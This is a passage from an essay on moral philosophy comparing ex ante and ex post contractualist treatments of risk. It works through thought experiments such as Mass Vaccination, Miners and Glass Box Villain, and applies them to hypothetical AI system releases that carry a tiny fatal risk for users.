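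Ex post contractualists reject the third premise. When Ann is alone, the doctor can expect that nobody will die. When there are a million children, somebody almost certainly will, and in their view that child's complaint has its full weight. Suikkanen reports that Frick answers with another child, Clara, who chooses Vaccine 2 for herself and dies. Frick holds that Clara has no complaint, since the gamble was a good one for her. A child who dies in the mass case took an identical gamble, and Frick thinks it would be odd if she had a complaint only because somebody else would have died had she survived. He argues that strengthening her complaint for that reason amounts to adding up different people's losses across possible worlds.

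Clara's case shows that a victim's own loss does not grow with the number of people exposed. An ex post contractualist can accept this and still say that the number of people exposed affects how likely it is that there will be a victim to whom the doctor owes a justification. Rüger defends this kind of aggregation by pointing out that one real person suffers the whole harm, whereas nobody suffers the sum of a million headaches.

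The fourth premise is the contractualist standard. If the doctor chooses Vaccine 2, she can tell each child that she did what was best for that child on the evidence she had, which she could not tell any of them if she chose Vaccine 1. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

Even if the decision was justified, the families of the children who die may have a claim to something further. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot account for what people intuitively owe to those who foreseeably suffer harm from useful but risky activities. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James treats compensation as a new decision, which depends on what efforts people could reasonably expect from then on. A developer could also promise compensation before release, making it part of each user's prospects. The promise would improve the prospects of a user who might be injured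 much more than those of a user who might die.

### When a benefit justifies the risk

One can apply the philosophers' argument to Release A, where each user's 1 in 10 million risk of death amounts to an expected loss of about 2.1 minutes. Let *b* be the value of the system to one user over the year, expressed in minutes of life. Compared with no release at all, the release improves that user's prospect if

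b > 0.0000001 × 40 years ≈ 2.1 minutes.

If every user's expected benefit outweighs their expected harm, nobody has an ex ante complaint on balance. A system that saves each user an hour a year would easily meet this condition, assuming an hour saved is worth as much as an hour of life.

The number of users does not appear in this formula. The chance of any death is about 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 users, and the developer should expect about 100 deaths with a billion, but each person's risk, benefit and strength of complaint stay the same. A utilitarian would multiply both sides by the number of users and reach the same answer. This illustrates a worry raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that ex ante contractualism may become utilitarianism in practice when everyone faces the same risks and benefits.

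The comparison changes if there is a safer way to release the system. Suppose a safeguard would remove the fault but slow the system down, so that each user would lose 30 seconds over the year. Every user would have better prospects with the safeguard, so each has a complaint against a release without it, however useful the system is. If each user would lose five minutes instead, every user would have better prospects without the safeguard, and an ex ante contractualist would leave it out, even though about ten people would die as a result.

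James argues that a decision that relies on totals must both produce a general benefit and leave nobody with a reasonable complaint against the risk she faces. In workplaces, James says, people can demand continual improvements in safety as long as these are affordable. People could make a similar demand of a developer that could cheaply reduce the risk in Release A.

Users may also benefit by different amounts. The user who gains least from Release A, such as someone who tries the system once and finds it useless, has the strongest complaint against it. An average benefit of an hour would not answer her complaint. Someone who bears a risk without using the system has an even stronger complaint, like people who live under flight paths but never fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life.

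A strict comparison of complaints would still permit flying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia finds it reasonable for Jeb to reject a rule that endangers him for other people's benefit. It suggests that contractualists consider broader principles, since Jeb does benefit from living in a society where people can pursue their own aims, even when this creates small risks for others. The same argument could be made to people whom an AI system endangers but does not serve, though it would be more convincing if they too had real freedom to impose comparable risks.

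### Priority for identified victims

In Mass Vaccination, Frick can choose Vaccine 2 without weighing one child's interests against another's. In the many decisions where people's interests do conflict, the ex ante view gives priority to identified victims.

In Frick's Miners case, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. But each of the 100 workers has a complaint only 2% as strong as Jones's, and contractualists do not add these complaints together. Frick therefore favors rescuing Jones.

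He argues that an ex post contractualist would have to let Jones die to save two others. Rüger disagrees, because two is only the expected number of lives saved. The chance that neglecting the safety work costs exactly two lives is about 27%, and the chance that it costs at least two is about 60%. An ex post contractualist can take these probabilities into account and might still rescue Jones.

Frick accepts that the priority has limits. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and he thinks that at some number like this one should let Jones die. Contractualism alone cannot explain this, so he adds a separate moral principle concerned with the overall loss of life. Rüger calls this addition ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could adopt the same principle to avoid their own unwelcome conclusions, such as choosing Vaccine 1.

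The numbers are more extreme for AI. Suppose the developer of Release A can either save one identified user from certain death or use the same resources to remove the fault. Each user's complaint about the fault is one ten-millionth as strong as the identified user's. Ex ante contractualism without Frick's extra principle implies that the developer should save the one user, even though about ten others would then die. With a billion users, about 100 would die, and the implication would be the same however many users there were.

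The person with the strongest complaint need not be in mortal danger. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz, 100 labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. If you don't, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being the one injured, so each has an ex ante complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. On a strict ex ante reading, you may leave the mine in place. By the same reasoning, an engineer could refuse to give up a free weekend to repair Release A, because losing a weekend is worse than losing 2.1 minutes of life.

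James avoids this conclusion about the mine by treating the case as an easy rescue. In his view, it is enough that each labourer has a substantial chance of grave harm and that the burden of helping is mild, so we should not discount each labourer's claim by the exact probability that he will be the victim. This works reasonably well for a 1% risk, but a 1 in 10 million risk is much harder to describe as substantial, so the reply does not obviously help the users of Release A.

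Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues for giving priority to identified victims without discounting anyone's complaint. In the paper's example, we must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person or destroy an opaque box that has a one-sixth chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska argues that we should destroy the box. If the box is empty, shooting at a real person to spare it would rest on the complaint of somebody who does not exist, and contractualism requires justification only to actual people.

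Zameska thinks this argument supports giving priority to identified victims. The argument seems better suited to the box than to Miners, because in Miners all 100 workers certainly exist and it is only uncertain whether any of them will die. The argument would also seem to favour destroying the box even if it had a one-sixth chance of containing 100 people. Zameska accepts that this looks implausible but attributes the problem to the contractualist ban on aggregation in general.

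### The doomed children nobody can name

Rüger first objects to Frick by changing one detail of Vaccine 3. His new vaccine, V3*, will also fail for exactly 1,000 children because of their genotype. Doctors have tested every child, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between the results and the names, so they know that 1,000 children will die but not which ones.

Each child's risk, as far as anyone can tell, is again 1 in 1,000. The expected utility is therefore 9.99, and the argument about Ann applies as it did to Vaccine 2. Frick therefore has to permit V3* while forbidding Vaccine 3. Rüger finds this unacceptable because in both cases 1,000 particular children are certain to die if the doctors go ahead, and the only difference is that in V3* the list has been lost.

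Rüger supports this with a further case. Suppose a second vaccine, V3**, would also fail for 1,000 unknown children, very probably a different group. The doctors have no reason to prefer either vaccine and pick V3* at random. They then recover the list naming the children V3* would fail, before they have used it. Rüger argues that they should not switch to V3**, because switching would arbitrarily help one group at the expense of the other. If learning the names gives them no reason to switch, the names do not matter morally.

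An ex ante contractualist who looks only at present prospects would have to switch from V3* to V3**, because the children on the recovered list now face certain death under V3*, while every child has only a small risk under V3**. If the doctors then learned whom V3** would kill and could no longer identify the victims of V3*, she would have to switch back. But the case does not fully prove Rüger's point. One might oppose switching because the random choice already gave both groups a fair chance, and that objection would not show that the victims' names are irrelevant when no random choice has been made.

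Frick discusses a similar vaccine, where a test could identify the children who would die but would be extremely expensive. He permits its use because he thinks there are limits to what people must spend on finding out more about each child. Rüger infers that Frick must also permit V3*, where no test can identify the children. Frick cannot reply that the deaths under Vaccine 2 are a matter of physical chance while those under V3* are already settled, because he treats all the probabilities in his examples as reflecting what people know.

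Steuwer objects to making permissibility depend on who can be identified. Contractualists ask whether an act is *justifiable* to each person, not whether anyone can actually deliver the justification. They already idealise by considering complaints that nobody will voice, so he sees no reason to restrict them to what the decision-maker knows.

Steuwer's example is a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which and has to give both the same treatment. If she considers them by name, each has a 50% chance of either disease, and their interests seem identical. Yet she knows that whatever she chooses will help one and harm the other. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself by treating this as a choice without any conflict of interests.

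Release B has the same structure as V3*, since it kills exactly ten users with an unrecognised condition. On Frick's version of the view, Release B is as easy to justify as Release A while nobody can tell who those users are, but far harder to justify once the developer has a list of them. This gives the developer an awkward reason not to identify these users, unless it has a duty to do so.

### Twenty-six hostages

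In Rüger's second objection, Glass Box Villain, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box has ordinary glass, and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. The villain will kill everyone unless you choose whether he shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but debris would permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing each one's utility from 10 to 9.5.

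When you can see Zeta, contractualists agree that you should save her. She stands to lose 10 and nobody else stands to lose more than 0.5. Rüger then makes the boxes opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage now has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, and the expected utilities are:

- **If the villain shoots at the weak box:** (25/26) × 10 + (1/26) × 0 ≈ 9.615.
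- **If he shoots at the 25 strong boxes:** (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 ≈ 9.519.

Every hostage has a better prospect if the shooter aims at the weak box. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the person inside die, although she would have saved that person if the glass had been clear. Rüger cannot see how opaque glass could make such a difference.

Rüger also thinks the result depends on aggregation. The number of hostages in strong boxes does not affect how much any of them would lose, yet it determines what the ex ante contractualist does. With 19 people in the strong boxes, each hostage would have a better prospect if the villain shot at those boxes. With 20, the two options are equal, and with 21 or more, each hostage has a better prospect if the villain shoots at the weak box. A utilitarian's answer changes at the same point, because 20 losses of 0.5 add up to one loss of 10.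 Rüger concludes that the ex ante view sacrifices one person to spare many others a relatively minor harm, which is what contractualists set out to avoid.

Frick's general answer is that one can count "the numbers without aggregating". On this account, the number of hostages matters because it changes each hostage's own chances, and no one's complaint is combined with anyone else's. Each hostage compares her own small risk of death with her own large risk of disfigurement, as she might when choosing between two medical treatments. All 26 would ask you to choose the weak box, including the person inside it. An ex post contractualist has to refuse this request, even though each hostage has good reasons of her own for making it.

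Rüger grants that his objection partly assumes what it is meant to prove, since someone who already believes that only prospects matter will accept the result. But he argues that contractualists in particular should find it troubling, because they oppose aggregation. Frick's extra principle about overall well-being would not help Frick avoid the result, because utilitarian reasoning also favours letting the person in the weak box die.

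Another possible reply, which Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger, is that the person in the weak box is already there, so her chance of being there is not really 1 in 26 and shooting at that box is not in her interest. Frick cannot use this reply and still permit V3*, because the doomed children's genotypes are also already settled. Steuwer can use it, since he would consider a complaint from "the person in the weak box" even when nobody knows who she is.

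The case also shows that the number of users can affect whether a risk is justified, although it doesn't in Release A. Suppose Release B expands from 100 million users to a billion, and none of the new users has the fatal condition. The same ten people die. But as far as anyone knows, each user's risk has fallen from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million, so on Frick's version of the view every complaint is a tenth as strong. The developer would make the ten deaths easier to justify just by signing up 900 million people who were never in danger.

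## Justifying a risk to the people who will in fact be harmed

An ex post contractualist would deny that adding users who are not harmed makes ten deaths easier to justify. She counts a victim's complaint at full strength even if nobody can identify the victim. The strongest complaint against Release B is therefore the same with a billion users as with 100 million, because in both cases someone loses the rest of their life.

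Scanlon took this position in 1998. Suikkanen lists Sophia Reibetanz, Michael Otsuka, Sune Holm and Rüger among its other defenders. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) support it with a principle of rational choice.

In the case of the unexploded mine, Reibetanz points out that you know one labourer will be injured. Knowing who he is wouldn't help you judge how bad the injury will be, so not knowing is no reason to discount his complaint. His undiscounted complaint outweighs yours, so you must remove the mine.

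### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Otsuka developed the view through a sequence of thought experiments, which Steuwer retells. In each, a comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill huge numbers of people unless the government intervenes. If the government stops it one way, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. The other way endangers forty million Californians, and the cases differ only in how it endangers them.

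In Dust, the case mentioned earlier, a cloud will kill the one Californian with a genetic predisposition, so the victim is already determined before the government decides. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a single ball, which kills one person. One death is again certain, but nothing determines the victim until the wheel spins. In Guns, the forty million guns operate independently, and the chance of at least one death is 63%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 8%.

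Each named Californian has the same 1 in 40 million risk in all three cases. An ex ante contractualist who relies on what anyone knows about named people will therefore find Johnson's complaint by far the strongest in each, and will let him keep his leg. Otsuka thinks this is the wrong answer in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer agrees only about Dust, because he thinks it matters whether the victim is already determined.

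A utilitarian could reach Otsuka's answer by adding up forty million small complaints. Contractualists cannot do this without giving up their view that we must free the worker in Scanlon's Transmitter Room case. He is suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Otsuka thinks Dust is different because the forty million small risks correspond to the death of one real person.

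### Why certain harm is a poor dividing line

The ex post contractualist's verdict on Guns is less clear, because there is a 37% chance that nobody will die. Reibetanz allows an evaluator to anticipate the victim's complaint only if harm is certain. On this version, the government may not use the wheel but may use the guns, because each complaint in Guns has only one forty-millionth the strength of a complaint against death.

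Steuwer, like Otsuka, objects that a trivial change can move a case across this line. Suppose a coin toss benefits Ann and harms Bob if the coin lands heads, and does the reverse if it lands tails. Harm to one of them seems certain, but the coin could land on its edge, and then neither would be harmed. If what mattered was whether harm was certain, this remote possibility would make the toss much easier to justify.

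Release B is certain to kill ten people, so each victim would have a full complaint. Release A has a 1 in 22,000 chance of killing nobody, so the strongest complaint against it would be one ten-millionth as strong, although both releases have the same expected number of deaths. A developer could make a forbidden release permissible by adding a tiny chance that the fault never causes any harm.

Victor Tadros nevertheless thinks we have a special reason to avoid certain harm. He compares an option that will kill exactly one person with an option that has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Tadros prefers the uncertain option. He argues that two deaths are not twice as hard to justify as one, because nobody suffers a double loss. Steuwer replies that a death should not count for less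 when somebody else dies too, because the loss to the person who dies is just as great.

### Discounting for the worst-off person

Steuwer rejects ex post contractualism but suggests a better version of it. The evaluator ranks everyone in each possible outcome by the strength of their complaint, with some rule for breaking ties. "The worst-off Californian" is whoever ranks first. The evaluator then discounts that person's complaint by the probability that even the worst-off person will escape harm.

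If everyone who dies loses the same amount, L, the k-th worst-off person has a complaint of strength

P(at least k people die) × L.

In Wheel, the worst-off person has a full complaint, L, and nobody else has any. In Guns, the worst-off person's complaint is 0.63L, the second worst-off person's is 0.26L, the third's is 0.08L, and so on. These fractions add up to one, which is the expected number of deaths. An ex ante contractualist divides the same expected harm into forty million equal complaints.

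In Release A, the discount on the worst-off user's complaint is only 0.005%, or about 16 hours of the 40 years she stands to lose. The tenth worst-off user has about 54% of a full complaint, and the twentieth has about 0.3%.

This reverses the ex ante verdict on the safeguard that would remove the fault but take five minutes of each user's time a year. An ex post contractualist would insist on the safeguard even if it took a month of each user's time. Users would then lose more than eight million years in total to prevent an expected loss of 400 years, but no single user would lose nearly as much as someone who dies.

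The strength of the worst-off user's complaint also depends on how many people use the system, as the following table shows for Release A's risk of 1 in 10 million.

| Users | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death | Worst-off user's discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 15 days |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3.8 years |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 25 years |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% | 40 years |
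| 1 billion | 100 | Almost 100% | 40 years |

The complaint grows stronger quickly at first but hardly changes between 100 million and a billion users, even though the expected number of deaths rises from ten to 100. An evaluator who considers only the strongest complaint will miss the 90 additional expected deaths.

Steuwer objects to this dependence on numbers. In his Water case, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. If the state government decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance of at least one death, and the ex post contractualist forbids the chemical. But if each county decides for itself, the chance of a death in Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, is just over 1%. That may be low enough for the county to go ahead, and other counties of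 that size could do the same. Everyone would then face the same risk that the state was not allowed to impose. A developer could similarly divide Release A into 10,000 releases with 10,000 users each, and the strongest complaint against each release would be worth about 15 days of life.

One reply is that contractualists assess principles rather than single acts, as Scanlon explains in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025). A principle that lets every county use the chemical has the same 63% chance of leading to a death as a decision by the state, so an ex post contractualist can reject both. She can treat the developer's 10,000 releases the same way. But a general principle about small risks would also cover many other activities, and the more activities it covers, the more certain it is that somebody will die.

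Steuwer also doubts that the worst-off person's complaint belongs to anyone. He imagines the US president justifying the decision to the victim. In Dust, the president can address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", a particular living person. In Wheel, the president can only address whoever turns out to die, and there is no such person before the wheel spins. If the government spares California, the wheel never spins, so Johnson will never learn for whose sake he lost his leg. Tomi Francis likewise objects that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. An ex post contractualist could tell Johnson that he lost his leg to protect forty million people, one of whom would otherwise have died. That seems a good reason, but it is hard to state as one person's complaint.

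### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that people's prospects are a poor guide when they merely reflect ignorance. In their main example, two ten-year-old boys will soon go blind, and a stranger can give them both one of two medicines. The equal medicine leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8, where full sight is 1). The risky medicine gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each boy has a 50% chance of each outcome, so his expected utility from the risky medicine is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825. This is higher than the 0.8 he would get from the equal medicine, so ex ante Pareto favours the risky one.

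The argument against choosing it runs as follows:

1. If Teresa knew that the risky medicine would give Adam full sight, she should choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake.
2. If she knew that it would give Bill full sight, she should choose the equal medicine for Adam's sake.
3. She knows that it will do one or the other.
4. If she knows that she would rightly rank two options in the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, she should rank them that way now.
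5. Therefore she should choose the equal medicine, even though the risky one gives both children better prospects.

The fourth premise is close to dominance, which Fleurbaey defends elsewhere with the example of the omniscient adviser. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also support the premise by imagining that each child has a guardian who cares only about that child. If the guardians know no more than Teresa, both will ask for the risky medicine. But suppose Teresa already knows that the medicine will favour Adam. She cannot justify giving it to Bill by saying that his guardian asked for it, because the guardian did so only out of ignorance. In the original case, she knows that one of the guardians would object if he had all the facts, though she does not know which.

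Contractualists might question whether Teresa should choose the equal medicine even with full information. The lucky child would lose 0.2 if she chose it, while the unlucky child would lose only 0.15 if she chose the risky medicine. If complaints depend only on the size of the loss, the lucky child has the stronger one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also assume that it matters more to help whoever is worse off. This assumption is not needed for Release A, because anyone who dies loses far more than any other user gains.

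The most serious objection to the argument concerns cases of genuine chance. Steuwer agrees that consent counts for little when it depends on not knowing certain facts, as it would in Dust. But in Water, a Californian who knew every fact about herself would still prefer a 1 in 40 million risk of death to losing a finger. Before the chemical takes effect, there is nothing more for a guardian to know. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that their principle only requires Teresa to consider each possible result, whether or not anyone could know it beforehand. This reply preserves the principle but removes much of the support it got from the appeal to guardians.

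The argument also does not apply to Release A as it stands. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their principle gives guidance only when one option is at least as good as the other in every possible state of the world. If Adam were the only patient, for example, Teresa would prefer the risky medicine in one state and the equal medicine in the other. Similarly, a fully informed developer choosing whether to release the system to everyone or to nobody would withhold it if she knew that someone would die, but would release it in the 1 in 22,000 case where nobody dies.

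Replacing "every possible state" with "almost every" would not help. Suppose somebody offers you a dollar to take a 1% risk of death. If you knew the outcome in advance, you would accept 99 times out of 100, but without that knowledge you should refuse. The choice depends on how much is at stake in each state as well as how likely that state is. Discounting the worst-off user's complaint takes account of both, so it is a better basis for objecting to Release A.

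The argument is compatible with fair chances having value. If having had an equal chance makes the unlucky child's impairment less unfair, it does so whichever child is unlucky, and Teresa can include this when she compares the results. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether this reduction in unfairness could justify the risky medicine.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their reasoning to breast cancer screening. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected burdens slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Not screening gave each woman slightly better prospects but led to more early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that someone acting purely as a woman's agent should not advise her to do something that is bad for her in expectation, but that public officials should also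 care about those who end up worst off. The officials might therefore move money from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if this slightly worsened each woman's prospects. A similar distinction could apply to AI, where a regulator may have duties that a developer acting as each user's agent would not.

### Flying, building and driving

The most common objection to ex post contractualism is that it would forbid too much. Ashford, Barbara Fried, James and Frick have raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who benefits all his life from other people's driving, until a careful driver accidentally kills him while he is walking his dog. If those benefits do not make up for his early death, he has a strong complaint against any principle that permits driving. People who would lose the ability to drive under a ban would have complaints too,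 but none as strong as his. In a large population, the same reasoning would rule out air travel, bridge building and much of public policy.

Discounting the worst-off user's complaint by the chance that anyone dies does little to help. Suppose Release A were a thousand times safer, with a risk of 1 in 10 billion for each user. The chance of any death among 100 million users would be about 1%, and the worst-off user's discounted complaint would be equivalent to losing nearly five months of life. If the system saved each user an hour a year, an ex post contractualist would still have to forbid the release, even though each user's expected loss would be about an eighth of a second.

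In Scanlon's original version of contractualism, the wrongness of an act depends on its consequences, which *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* identifies as a further problem. Evaluators who use the probabilities known beforehand avoid this problem, but they still have to explain why driving is permissible. The paper argues that the ex ante alternative has equally serious problems, which restrict it to a small set of stylised cases.

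The worry about prohibition is part of a wider concern about how demanding contractualism is. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism*, argues that it would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world that people could realistically bring about. Scanlon now accepts that his account appears to require more than many of our considered judgments do. But he warns against judging demands only from the position of those who have to give something up, since other people must live with the result if they refuse. For air travel, this means considering the people under the flight paths as well as the passengers.

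Scanlon thinks a conflict of this kind might lead us to revise our judgments, change the theory's account of which reasons count, or give up the theory. Few contractualists are willing to conclude that driving and flying are wrong, so most replies propose changes to that account.

Scanlon originally replied that people need only take a reasonable level of precaution. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James argues that this will not work for an ex post contractualist. Further precautions may be burdensome, and those who would bear the burden can object. But on the ex post view, their objection competes with a much stronger complaint against premature death. The reply works better for an ex ante contractualist, who compares the burden of precautions to a small risk of death. According to Endörfer, people often invoke compensation to justify risky activities. However, compensation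 cannot restore what a dead person has lost.

### The deaths a ban would cause

A more promising reply is that bans can also kill people. Suikkanen credits Holm and James with the point that activities such as aviation save lives as well as take them. A ban on driving, for instance, would stop ambulances from reaching patients. The objection to ex post contractualism relies on the near certainty that a widespread activity will kill somebody, but a ban affecting millions of people may be just as certain to do so. The worst-off person under the ban would then have as strong a complaint as the worst-off person without it.

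Scanlon breaks ties of this kind by counting how many people have the strongest complaint on each side. Driving would then be permissible if banning it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Otsuka has criticised Scanlon's argument for this tie-breaker, but Rüger finds it highly plausible that we should satisfy two equally strong claims rather than one.

This reply would permit a vaccine that prevents more deaths than it causes, but it does not justify activities that bring only convenience or pleasure. If Release A merely saves its users an hour of paperwork, withholding it may cause no deaths, and the complaint of the user who dies would still be decisive.

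Even where the reply applies, it gives deaths extreme priority over everything else. Suppose an airline network will kill twelve people a year, while a ban would kill ten by forcing passengers onto more dangerous roads. If the victims have equally strong complaints, the ex post contractualist must ban the flights, no matter how many people would lose their holidays or jobs. She avoids forbidding every risky activity, but whether many activities are permitted would depend on a small difference in the number of deaths.

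### The burden of living under risk

Suikkanen tries to solve the problem with a "risk-acknowledging" version of ex post contractualism, which counts realised harm at full strength but also lets people object to having lived under a serious risk. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith as the target. If the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain that Jones exposed him to a serious risk. If it fires, Smith has this complaint as well as a complaint about his death. A contractualist can add the two complaints together because both belong to Smith.

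Suikkanen argues that counting the burden of living under risk can justify Vaccine 2 in Frick's Mass Vaccination case. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 suffers the worst realised harm, but she lived under only a small risk. Under Vaccine 1, every child has a paralysed leg and also lived under a certainty of paralysis. If that burden counts for enough, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is stronger overall.

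One can estimate how much it would have to count by using Rüger's figures, on which death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2. Suppose the burden of living under a risk is k times the expected harm. The strongest complaints are then:

- **Vaccine 1:** 2 + 2k
- **Vaccine 2:** 10 + 0.01k

The complaint against Vaccine 1 is stronger only if k is more than about 4, which means that the burden of risk counts for more than about four times the expected harm. This seems far too much. In Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, Smith's expected harm is 10/6, or about 1.7. If k were 4 and the gun did not fire, he would still have a complaint of about 6.7, two-thirds as strong as a complaint against death. Yet Suikkanen grants that we might think Smith's complaint about the risk is much weaker than his complaint about being killed.

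Suikkanen does not say that the burden is proportional to expected harm, but the difficulty would remain under a different formula. To outweigh the death, the certainty of paralysis would have to add at least 8 to a complaint about paralysis worth only 2. It is hard to see what this added complaint is about, since a child who is certain to be paralysed faces no danger beyond the paralysis itself. The result is even stranger for Release A. If each user loses an hour because the system is withheld, the certainty of losing that hour would have to be about as bad as losing 40 years of life.

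Suikkanen regards this flexibility as an advantage, because some version of the view will fit whatever we think about cases where many people's interests conflict with one person's. But if we choose the weights to fit our judgments, the theory is of little use for testing those judgments. Rüger makes a similar criticism of pluralist versions of contractualism, which he thinks have too many free parameters.

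The proposal is more convincing when somebody will die whichever option we choose. The strongest complaints about realised harm are then equal, and the burden of living under risk can decide between the options. Suikkanen defends aviation by arguing that a ban would cause comparable harms and expose people to more serious risks. Each person could object to the ban on her own behalf, without adding other people's losses to her own. If everyone is equally exposed, however, the option with the lower risk of death for each person also has fewer expected deaths, so counting deaths would favour the same option.

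Suikkanen also applies the view to Frick's Miners case, where money could be spent either on rescuing a trapped miner or on making the mine safer. He thinks we should rescue the miner if there are 100 other workers, because leaving him to die would also break an assurance that people will help each other in an emergency. If there are a million workers, the safety work would save about 20,000 lives, and he thinks the workers' complaints about living under risk should prevail.

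But each worker's risk is the same in both versions of the case, so it is not obvious why her complaint should be stronger when there are more workers. Suikkanen answers that the complaint is against a general principle. If society always rescued identified victims, however many other people died as a result, each person would face such dangers repeatedly. This explains why the principle would be dangerous to live under, but it makes the answer depend on how often similar choices arise, not just on how many people work in the mine.

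## Users whose high risk is hidden in the average

Suikkanen's miners all face the same danger, as do the users of Release A, but users of a real system face different levels of danger. Suppose a release has Release A's average risk of 1 in 10 million a year, but only one user in a thousand is in any danger. With 100 million users, the expected number of deaths is still ten, but 100,000 people bear all of the risk. Each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year, which British regulators treat as the limit of tolerable risk for the public.

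For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is an expected loss of about 35 hours. If the system saves each user an hour a year, a vulnerable user facing that risk loses far more time in expectation than she gains, although the average user's expected loss is only 2.1 minutes. But if neither she nor the developer can tell that she is vulnerable, both will put her risk at the average of 1 in 10 million. An ex ante evaluator has to decide which of these probabilities determines the strength of her complaint.

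The table compares this release, labelled "Hidden group", with Release A and with Release B, which is certain to kill ten users who have an unrecognised condition. It gives the strongest complaint against each, measured in expected loss of life.

| How the evaluator measures complaints | Release A | Hidden group | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, from what the developer knows | 2.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
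| The same, once the developer can identify vulnerable users | 2.1 minutes | 35 hours | 40 years |
| Ex ante, from the risk each user really faces | 2.1 minutes | 35 hours | 40 years |
| Ex post | Almost 40 years | Almost 40 years | 40 years |

An ex post contractualist sees almost no difference between the three releases, and a utilitarian sees none, because each has ten expected deaths. Ex ante prioritarians, however, must choose between the two probabilities. On the square-root scale used earlier, Release B's loss is 31.6 if every user has a 1 in 10 million risk. If ten users are certain to die and the rest are safe, the loss is 63.2, the same as on the ex post formula.

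### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic probability measures how confident someone should be, given what she knows. Objective chance doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Steuwer illustrates the difference with a fair coin. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. After the toss, someone who covers the coin with her hand will still give heads a probability of 0.5, but only because she hasn't seen how it landed. If a prize goes to whoever has the earliest birthday in the year and nobody knows the birthdays, all the entrants have the same epistemic probability of winning, although the winner is already settled.

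The risk of 1 in 10 million is an objective chance in Release A, but in Release B it reflects only what the developer doesn't know.

Steuwer proposes objective ex ante contractualism as an alternative to Frick's reliance on epistemic probability. It discounts a complaint only by the objective improbability of the harm. If someone is already destined to be harmed, her complaint is therefore not discounted, even if nobody can identify her. This is why Steuwer would protect the victim in Dust but not the one in Wheel.

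Steuwer's main argument uses Frick's own distinction between luckless and doomed victims. Broome points out that losing after a fair draw differs from never having had a chance, and Steuwer extends this point to harms. We can truthfully tell a luckless victim, but not a doomed one, that she could easily have escaped.

He supports this with a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have had to fly. The plan would have raised each pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but the base rejected it.

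In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off after the draw without knowing whose plane carries bombs. Those who find their planes empty can land safely elsewhere. Each pilot has an epistemic risk of 50% at take-off, compared with 75% under the ordinary plan. An ex ante contractualist who relies on epistemic risk could give the order, as could an ex post contractualist, since fewer pilots would die. Steuwer would forbid it because half of the pilots are already doomed at take-off. The draw gave each of them a fair chance, but the order to take off fails Frick's decomposition test.

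With 100 pilots, Steuwer's position results in 25 more deaths on average, so the example will persuade only people who share his reaction to it. Nir Eyal suggests a different explanation for the reaction, that the case seems wrong because the commanders themselves would be killing their pilots. Steuwer replies that he would feel the same if saboteurs had removed the fuel and the commanders only declined to call the planes back.

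### Doubts about objective chance

If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, every victim is doomed, and the distinction seems to disappear. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level and thinks a moral theory is much less attractive if it depends on them.

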